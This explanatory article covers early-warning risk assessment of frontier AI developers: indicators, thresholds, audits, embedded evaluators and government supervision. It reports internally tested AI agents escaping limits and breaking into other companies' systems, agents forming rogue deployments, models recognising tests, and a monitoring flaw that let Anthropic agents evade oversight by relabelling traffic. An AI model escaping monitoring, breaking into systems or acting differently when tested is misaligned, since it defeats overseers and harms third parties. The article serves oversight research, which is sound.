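# Periodic risk assessment of frontier AI developers with early-warning indicators

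## What an early-warning assessment of an AI developer is

An early-warning assessment of an AI developer is a check, repeated at regular intervals, on whether a serious failure at that company is becoming more likely. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. In each assessment round, the assessor collects measurements from inside and outside the company, compares them with values fixed beforehand, lets experts correct the result if they can give a reason, and issues a rating. Other fields used this approach first. The International Monetary Fund, for example, rates the risk of a government debt crisis by combining statistical signals over three time spans with the judgement of its staff.

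Interest in such assessments arises because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their dangers arrives slowly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. An early-warning system forces someone to write down in advance how much evidence is enough, though it doesn't remove the dilemma.

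### The basic terms

The figures in these examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time | OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in 2026 |
| Stress event | The bad outcome, defined in advance, that the assessment should warn of | A developer's own AI agents break into another company's servers |
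| Indicator | A quantity or graded observation that should change before a stress event | The share of internal agent activity that the developer monitors |
| Horizon | How far ahead an indicator looks | Monitoring coverage today bears on the next six months |
| Threshold | A value, fixed in advance, at which an indicator changes the signal | Coverage below 95% |
| Mechanical signal | The low, moderate or high result that a fixed rule yields, without discretion | "High", because three of five indicators crossed their thresholds |
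| Override | A recorded decision by experts to depart from the mechanical signal | Experts choose "moderate", because the unmonitored agents had no network connection |
| Rating | The final result of a round, after any override | "Moderate", with the override and its reason printed beside it |

The stress event is the hardest of these to define. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, offers one candidate. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, which reproduces the definition. Such an event clearly merits a warning, but an assessor has almost no past cases to learn from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists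 identifying events without historical precedent among the field's unsolved problems.

Counting smaller incidents as well as large ones gives more cases to study. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, include a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. But small incidents help predict large ones only if they share causes, and there have been too few large incidents to check whether they do.

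*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) separates key risk indicators, which measure how large a danger is, from key control indicators, which measure how well a safeguard against it works. The framework starts from a risk tolerance, for instance a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A risk model then breaks the path to that outcome into steps, and experts estimate what each step contributes. They might estimate which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Success at that task becomes the risk threshold. Once a model crosses it, the paired control indicator must reach a minimum score, the control threshold. Setting any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold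 determines the third. A rising capability score is therefore a warning mainly when the matching safeguard fails to keep up.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Assessors get much of their information from documents that the developers write themselves. One such document is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer states which capabilities would make its models dangerous and which safeguards it will have in place when a model reaches them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, most commonly for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine give conditions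 for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

In its framework, OpenAI commits to holding back a model that reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", the company needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Google DeepMind's framework includes a small early-warning system. The company runs tests at intervals, and an "alert threshold" flags when a model may reach a critical level before the next tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper that scored these frameworks, gave Google DeepMind's framework half marks for tracking risk because it follows little besides capabilities.

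California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But developers still write their own frameworks and choose the thresholds. Campos and colleagues say the early frameworks lacked a well-defined risk tolerance, so risk could rise steadily without any developer breaking its commitments. An outside assessor therefore has to check both whether the company follows its framework and whether following it would limit risk enough.

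### How it differs from a model test, an audit and an investigation

A model evaluation measures what one model can do, usually before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside assessments of long-horizon autonomy, deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. These tests are valuable, but they do not show how the company uses the model internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators have typically worked through an external interface and could not see the live systems in which the developer runs the same model. This gap is large because companies often use their most capable versions internally before release, as *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes. The tests themselves have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report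 that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could stay hidden until after release.

An audit checks whether a company complies with a written standard. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party to audit them every year. The weak point of an audit is the standard. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most risk-management standards for AI predate frontier systems and address narrow ones. A company could therefore comply fully and still pose a danger that the standard doesn't mention.

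Investigations begin after something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Better access would have helped, but even a perfect investigation explains only one event and doesn't show how close other companies came to the same thing.

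A periodic assessment examines the company as a whole. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed regular assessments of each company "as an entity", and METR published its first in May 2026, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main findings, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), were that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. A test of one model at release seems unlikely to support that forecast, which concerns the company's monitoring and where the company is heading as much as any model.

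Periodic assessment can miss dangers that develop and cause harm between rounds. An assessor who sees only what the company chooses to show may also end up rating the company's presentation rather than its actual risk. These limitations are partly why OpenAI and Anthropic have come under pressure to host embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company.

### One round in seven steps

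1. **Define the event.** The assessor writes down what will count as a stress event, precisely enough that two people with the same facts would later agree on whether it happened.
2. **Obtain access.** The assessor and the developer agree on which systems, documents and staff the assessor may see. Many of the most informative figures, such as how many experiments AI agents run or how much code they write, are proprietary, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes.
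3. **Read the indicators at three horizons.** Short means up to 6 months ahead, medium 6 to 24 months, and long beyond 24 months.
4. **Compute the mechanical signal.** A fixed rule turns the readings into low, moderate or high. The same data give the same answer whoever does the sum.
5. **Apply judgement.** Experts may override the signal, if they record why.
6. **Act.** The rating sets off measures that the parties agreed on beforehand, such as closer monitoring of internal agents or a delay to a training run.
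7. **Check past warnings.** The assessor compares earlier ratings with what then happened, and adjusts the indicators and thresholds.

The order of some steps matters. An assessor who defined the event after seeing the data could always find a definition that made the company look fine, or terrible. The fixed rule comes before the experts so that they have to argue against an existing result and cannot quietly drift towards the answer that suits the developer or their own prior views. But a rule covers only what its makers thought of, and AI developers regularly do things that nobody anticipated. Mehta borrows a compromise from bank regulation called "guided discretion", in which officials must respond publicly to a standard index but keep the final decision.

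Step 6 is an important part of the assessment. Mehta starts from the complaint that researchers have built many tools for finding AI risks but far fewer for making sure the findings reach someone who can act on them in time.

### Why three horizons

Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. Indicators that change just before an event give very little lead time. For example, if a developer catches its agents escaping a test environment twice in one month, that is strong evidence of trouble, but if a serious break-in follows three weeks later, the developer has little time to rebuild its monitoring.

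Suppose instead that the same company's board loses its power to block a release. Early indicators like this one leave more time to act, but it is less certain that they will matter. Years may pass before the board's loss of power has any effect, and it may never have one if the managers turn out to be careful or the technology stalls.

Medium-horizon indicators fall between the two. If a developer expects to have a model with dangerous hacking skills in nine months but needs twelve months to prepare adequate safeguards, its safety margin is minus three months. It can still hire people or slow down. But the margin depends on two forecasts, and either could be wrong by more than three months.

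Reading all three together lets an assessor see when a company's present condition is good but its prospects are poor, or the reverse. The reliability of this assessment depends on the indicators, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies a lack of real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid capability gains.

### False alarms and misses

Each round has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it produces a warning and whether a stress event follows within the horizon. The counts below are invented for illustration. They assume 100 rounds, 5 of which precede a stress event, and a rule that correctly triggers a warning in 4 of those 5 rounds and falsely triggers one in a fifth of the other 95.

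| | Stress event follows | No stress event follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Correct warning (4) | False alarm (19) |
| **No warning** | Miss (1) | Correct silence (76) |

The rule gives a warning 23 times and is right 4 times, or about one time in six. Even a decent rule gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare. An assessor who never warned would be right in 95 rounds of 100, against 80 for the rule, but would be useless. Counting correct answers is therefore a poor way to judge a warning system. It is better to consider how many misses a lower threshold prevents, how many false alarms it adds, and how much harm each miss or false alarm does.

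The table also leaves out timing and the effect of the warning itself. A correct warning goes in the same cell whether it comes a day or a year before the event. Worse, a warning that leads a company to fix the problem may be recorded as a false alarm, because the event never happened.

METR warned about rogue deployments in May 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in followed that summer. OpenAI had started the agents involved itself, for a test, and they then left it. Whether METR's warning counts as correct therefore depends on how "rogue deployment" is defined. Step 1 is meant to settle such disputes in advance.

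### Who does the parts today

The parts of this design already exist in AI, but different parties are responsible for them. Developers write the frameworks and run most of the tests. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These regular reports cover the right subject, but each developer writes its own.

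Outside evaluators supply independent evidence. METR assesses companies, tests models and investigates incidents. In November 2026, OpenAI announced access for four groups, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Rating groups work mostly from public information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies letter grades for their safety practices, rather than warning of a defined event within a defined time. Governments set the reporting and audit requirements and receive the incident reports.

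None of these bodies runs the whole assessment round. Mehta's proposal comes closer. Reports would go to a government clearing house, and controls would tighten as risk rose on three numerical measures. But it is still a proposal for a voluntary pilot, and neither of the two American agencies Mehta suggests for the job has a mandate to make developers report.

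## Choosing the event, the interval and the access

Anyone running the whole assessment round first has to decide which event to warn of, how often to assess the developer and how much access to request. These decisions depend on one another. If only insiders can observe an event, an assessor who works from public documents can't warn of it. Writing only one report a year wastes much of the access that an on-site assessor has.

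### Three candidates for the stress event

The most obvious stress event is a serious incident in the outside world. Almost no past cases meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, but some would meet a lower threshold. Charnock and colleagues list break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all of which began in the companies' own tests and came to light in the summer of 2026. Such events are easier to observe because they have victims, although Anthropic's initially went unnoticed. A reliable warning would be extremely valuable because nobody disputes the harm. But with so few cases, it is hard to see how anyone could show that the warning was reliable.

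The assessor could instead warn that a developer will cross a capability threshold without the safeguards it promised. This could happen with each new model, so one developer may have several chances a year to break its promise. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has broken its promise, since the developer holds most of the evidence. The developer can also rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it withdrew its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Still, this kind of warning comes before anyone gets hurt, and the developer can respond by finishing the safeguard or holding back the model.

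The remaining candidate is a developer losing control of a system that it runs internally. This may happen much more often. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, ITPro reports. A plaintiff has an incentive to overcount, but even eight real cases would give an assessor something to learn from. However, usually only the developer can see these events, and only those its monitoring catches. A company that improves its monitoring will therefore find more incidents and seem to be getting worse. The value of a warning also varies a lot, because some of these incidents are trivial and others could have become disasters.

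Loss of internal control still looks like the best event to build a warning around, if the definition excludes trivial cases and the assessor can look inside the company. A workable definition might read: "Within six months, AI agents that the developer runs internally gain unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, or operate for more than 24 hours without the monitoring that company policy requires." But this definition doesn't cover a customer who uses a released model to make a weapon. The assessor should rate that danger separately, using a missing safeguard as the event.

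### How often to look

An annual round is too slow for companies that change this quickly. If an assessor had visited Anthropic in June 2026 and returned a year later, all three of those unreleased models would have finished training in between. The models are also improving faster. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

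Quarterly rounds would catch most new models within a few months but would be difficult in practice. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so an assessor who repeated it every quarter would have about two weeks between studies. That study also concentrated on the speed of AI research, which is only part of what a full assessment would cover.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest matching the interval to what is being assessed. Governance and safety culture change slowly enough for periodic study, while software settings need continuous automated checks. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so assessors should state the assumptions behind each finding and treat it as lapsed when those assumptions fail. For example, an assessor might conclude that a company's agents are safe because they cannot reach the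 internet. If the company gives them a web browser the following week, that conclusion no longer holds, even if the next assessment is not yet due.

Charnock and colleagues go further and argue for a continuous presence inside the company. Evaluators who stay can follow a fix until it works, and they don't have to renegotiate access or relearn the systems for each assessment. Regulators in other industries already do this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The drawbacks are the demand on scarce evaluators and the risk that they become too close to the company. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators who work elsewhere periodically review the findings.

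Combining continuous access with quarterly ratings seems best. Fixed dates let the assessor compare one round with the next and stop the developer from choosing a flattering moment. But the developer can tidy up before each date, so the assessor should also make some unannounced checks.

A serious incident should trigger an unscheduled review, as should a new model entering internal use, a large expansion of what agents may do, or a change that weakens monitoring. The assessor wouldn't have time to complete a full assessment after every such event. It makes more sense to update the indicators that the event affects, recompute the signal, and start a full round only if the signal changes or the event was a serious incident.

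### Reports that developers already owe

Several laws and policies already set reporting intervals. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California, followed by New York and Illinois, lets companies design their own risk management, makes them disclose evidence about it, and has public bodies verify their claims. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which come from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, set out how dangerous the company thinks its models are and how its safeguards address the danger.

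| Interval | What the developer must do | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's SB 53 |
| 72 hours | Report a safety incident | New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 |
| 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report a serious incident | EU Code of Practice |
| 15 days | Report any other critical safety incident | California's SB 53 |
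| 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's SB 53 |
| 3 to 6 months | Publish a Risk Report | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3 |
| 6 months | Update the safety report on its most capable models | EU Code of Practice |
| 12 months | Review its safety framework | California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice |
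| 12 months | Hire a third party to audit compliance with the law | Illinois' SB 315 |

The shortest deadlines all concern incidents, and they begin only when the developer learns of one. A developer that didn't notice its agents escaping would therefore not report it. California's quarterly summaries are more useful for early warning because they cover internal use, where loss of control would begin. But the phrase "another reasonable schedule" permits longer gaps between summaries. The summaries also go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so an outside assessor would have to ask the developer for a copy.

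Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a regular assessment round. They appear often enough to be useful, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR has reviewed several of them over the past year. Their weakness is that Anthropic writes them and can change the policy that requires them.

### What the assessor gets to see

An assessor with only public documents can compare companies' stated policies but can't find out whether the safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad results.

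Confidential reports help considerably. For its May 2026 report, METR sent the four companies a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, internal use and monitoring, and the answers included unpublished information. But an assessor who relies on a questionnaire learns only what the company knows about itself, and only on the subjects the assessor thought to ask about.

The best evidence for going further comes from a pilot in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its system for monitoring internal agents. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could escape the monitor by changing a single setting so that its traffic was labelled as something else. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.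 It also found a bug that left unmonitored the calls of subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task. Anthropic had not known about these weaknesses, so it could have reported high monitoring coverage in good faith while the true figure was lower.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The first of their four AI Assurance Levels corresponds to the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two levels infeasible for now, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. A "moderate" rating based on public documents therefore means much less than one based on three months inside the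 company, so the assessor should print the level of access beside the rating.

### Embedded assessments

Employee-like access requires a lot of detailed agreement. In their September 2026 paper for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Charnock and colleagues organise it around seven questions:

1. What may evaluators examine?
2. How may they gather information?
3. How long do they stay?
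4. When do assessments take place?
5. What terms govern access, security and independence?
6. What do the evaluators publish?
7. To whom do they take serious concerns?

On the first question, they recommend starting with three areas. Evaluators would test whether monitoring covers the agents' important activity and whether someone acts on its alerts. They would check whether agents can escape their restrictions or obtain credentials they don't need. They would also study alignment, or whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, both during and after training. Studying alignment this way requires access to intermediate versions of a model because bad behaviour can appear during training and then stop being visible. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, for instance, the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%.

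Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refused a request would have to explain why. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information but couldn't remove a finding for being unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, as the system matured, to government.

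Much of this is still a proposal. The METR pilot tested agent monitoring, but Charnock and colleagues know of no trial of the second area, security controls and permissions. They also concede that voluntary assessment can penalise the companies that take part. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. An AI developer that invites evaluators in could face similar demands, while a more secretive rival avoids them. That seems a good reason to make such assessments compulsory eventually.

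### Whether developers have kept their promises

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both men and the leaders of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that month, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That pledge is weaker, because a company can meet it without letting an auditor work inside the company.

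Anthropic had made a reasonable start by late November. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. METR's 11-week study appeared three weeks later. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish described that study as separate from the embedded programme. He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and helped others to go faster. He may be right, but such redactions mean that even an assessor with excellent access may be unable to show the public why it reached its rating.

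OpenAI has kept the promise to host evaluators but has not given them the access that Altman described. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a separate task for each of the four outside groups. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its six-person team will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

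None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter someone with bad news. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

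Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work. If OpenAI won't confirm an employee's statement and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo can't publish the statement but can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. These terms are useful, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor would need that information to rate the company.

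Evaluators' independence from the developer is also in doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with control their own conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

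Financial ties create further conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and that the two run a joint business group. METR accepts no payment for its work, but according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it uses model access and computing credits provided by AI companies. That is a smaller conflict than Accenture's, though METR still depends on the companies' goodwill for access.

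### The case for government supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should have a right to such access. He defines supervision as the power of officials to demand non-public information, together with discretion over what to do with it. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, ask for more information when something worried them, and observe internal meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices between companies. If they found serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

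The argument for supervision is that many of the gravest risks are still speculative, and detailed rules written now could soon be obsolete. Supervision lets a government learn about the technology and detect trouble early without imposing strict requirements before the evidence supports them. It also covers models that a company uses internally and never releases.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills says that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation would work, the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. The first condition is the easiest to dispute, since a law could require embedded assessments by private evaluators without creating a supervisor. But those evaluators could only report their findings, and someone else would still need the power to act on them. OpenAI's terms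 also show how much a developer may restrict evaluators when the law doesn't require access.

Regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee, is probably the most serious objection. AI companies can pay far more than governments, so a supervisor may hesitate to offend a future employer. Daily contact with a company can also make supervisors lenient, and outsiders would find this hard to spot because the work is confidential. Bank regulation offers some remedies. Agencies can move supervisors between companies at least every five years, have other bodies review their work, and examine one issue across several companies at once. US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. These measures would help, but they all require many qualified people, who are scarce in AI.

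Cost is a weaker objection. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for six AI developers would total 90 to 120 people, and the government could charge the developers fees to cover them, as financial regulators commonly do. Hiring people who understand the technology would be harder than paying for them. Wills thinks that public service and real decision-making power would attract some. This is plausible but untested at this scale.

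Supervisors would also still depend on what the company supplies. Even a large team can't read everything, so it has to rely on summaries and on staff who know where the important records are. Defenders of supervision reply that officials can demand the underlying records, interview employees at any level and scrutinize a company more closely if they catch it hiding something. They add that audits and voluntary assessments depend on the company even more. This is a good argument for preferring supervision to those alternatives, but it gives less reason to believe that supervisors would catch a determined company that hid its problems well.

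## Short-horizon indicators: capabilities, safeguards and incidents now

Once an assessor has access, the next six months are the easiest period to judge, because most of what will determine the risk already exists. Tests of dangerous capabilities show what the developer's models could do if they escaped control, and measurements of safeguards show how likely the developer is to stop the models. Incidents and near misses show what has already gone wrong.

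### Dangerous capabilities

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades hacking tasks in four levels, from novice to expert. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models began in 2025 to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. Models could also finish hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time. Both results are relevant to loss of control, because an agent needs hacking skill and the ability to keep working without help to break into another organisation's systems. AISI also found that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, but that matters mainly for misuse by customers, which the assessor rates separately.

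### Working through one pair of indicators

A high score is a warning mainly when safeguards lag behind it, so Campos and colleagues pair each key risk indicator with a key control indicator. They give a fictional example. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, its developer must reach security level 3, a grade for how hard the model is to steal. The aim is to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Some invented numbers show how a developer could get from the aim to the required control:

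1. The risk tolerance is a 1% chance a year of $500 million in damage.
2. Experts estimate that criminals who stole a model with a 60% score would have a 20% chance of causing that much damage.
3. The chance of theft must therefore stay below 5% a year, because 5% of 20% is 1%.
4. Security specialists judge that level 2 leaves a 10% chance of theft and level 3 a 3% chance, so the developer needs level 3.

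If the model scores 62% and the company is at level 2, the company has crossed the risk threshold without the required control. Under the framework, it must stop development until that control is in place. At level 3, it can continue with the same score. If a later model would give the thieves a 50% chance of success, however, the highest acceptable chance of theft would fall to 2%, and level 3 would no longer be enough.

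This calculation covers only theft. Customers could also misuse the model through its ordinary interface, so the developer would have to divide the 1% between the two routes. It would also need a second control indicator for misuse, such as the number of conversations per month in which users bypass the model's safeguards.

The second step is the weakest because linking capabilities to risk numerically remains hard, as Campos and colleagues concede. An expert who estimated 40% instead of 20% would halve the acceptable chance of theft. But writing the estimate down at least lets other experts challenge it.

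Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule of this form that OpenAI already applies to its internal systems. The rule covers models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, whenever they use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking capabilities and extended the rule to all of Astra's tool use. The model's capability is the risk indicator here, while monitoring coverage and response time are the control indicators.

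### Setting an alert threshold

A developer that tests a model every few months could discover that the model passed a critical level weeks earlier. An alert threshold, set below the critical level, is meant to prevent this. Google DeepMind uses one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers not yet at the frontier, includes "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as thresholds for hazardous capabilities. The template starts with preliminary tests that need few resources.

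The gap between the two levels should depend on how far a model could improve before the developer tests it again and responds. A simple formula is:

**Alert threshold = critical level − fastest plausible monthly gain × (months between tests + months needed to respond) − measurement error**

Suppose the critical level is a score of 60%, models gain at most 4 points a month, the developer needs a month to respond, and the test is accurate to within 3 points. With quarterly tests, the alert threshold is 60 − 4 × (3 + 1) − 3, or 41%. With monthly tests, it is 49%. When tests are less frequent, alerts must therefore go off at a lower score, and more of them will be false alarms. A developer can reduce false alarms by paying for more frequent tests.

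Developers can also schedule tests by training compute instead of calendar time. OpenAI's original framework called for tests at every doubling of effective training compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. When OpenAI revised the framework, it explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule based only on training compute would miss those improvements. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend testing at fixed time intervals as well.

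The formula also assumes fairly steady progress. If a new model is 25 points better than the last, it will cross a 19-point gap in one step. The developer should therefore test each new model before staff start using it, even if no scheduled test is due.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have developed a similar scheme, with red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines for concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them. The assessor defines each scenario by specifying the setting in which the model operates, the source of the threat and the capability that makes it possible.

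Models below the yellow line are in the green zone, and developers may use them routinely with continuous monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were in the yellow zone for self-replication or for deception and scheming. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

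It seems best for assessors to treat results like the last one as yellow as a rule, since a wrong guess about biological weapons would do much more harm than extra safeguards. OpenAI took this approach with Astra when it tightened monitoring because the model might have critical capabilities.

The hacking results also became outdated quickly. Thirteen months after the Shanghai tests, OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the top level of its own cybersecurity scale. The models and scales differ, so this doesn't prove that any one model family went from green to red. But a yellow line is of little use if models can cross the whole yellow zone between two assessments.

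### Concordia's monitoring of 15 developers

Concordia AI has also built a platform that repeats such measurements. It tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score, a safety score and a Risk Index in each area. The capability tests include Cybench, and the safety tests measure, for instance, how often a model refuses harmful requests, resists 31 methods of bypassing its safeguards, or answers honestly.

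The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest Risk Index of any model rose by 31% in hacking, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. Only 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful prompts in one biology test, and 35% refused fewer than half.

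This platform is valuable because it applies the same tests to every company, which developers' own reports do not. But its headline figure for the highest index is a record high, so it would not fall even if every later model were safer. The figures from the third quarter of 2025 are also much too old to support a forecast for the next six months.

A bigger problem is that the index covers models, not how companies use them. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low Risk Indices in all four areas, including loss of control. Within a year, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during internal tests. Those were newer models, and Concordia hadn't claimed to predict such events. Still, an assessor who relied on the index would have ranked two of the companies involved among the safest.

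### When a model recognises the test

Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model whether it was in a test. The model correctly identified standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to behave better in it, but doesn't mean it will.

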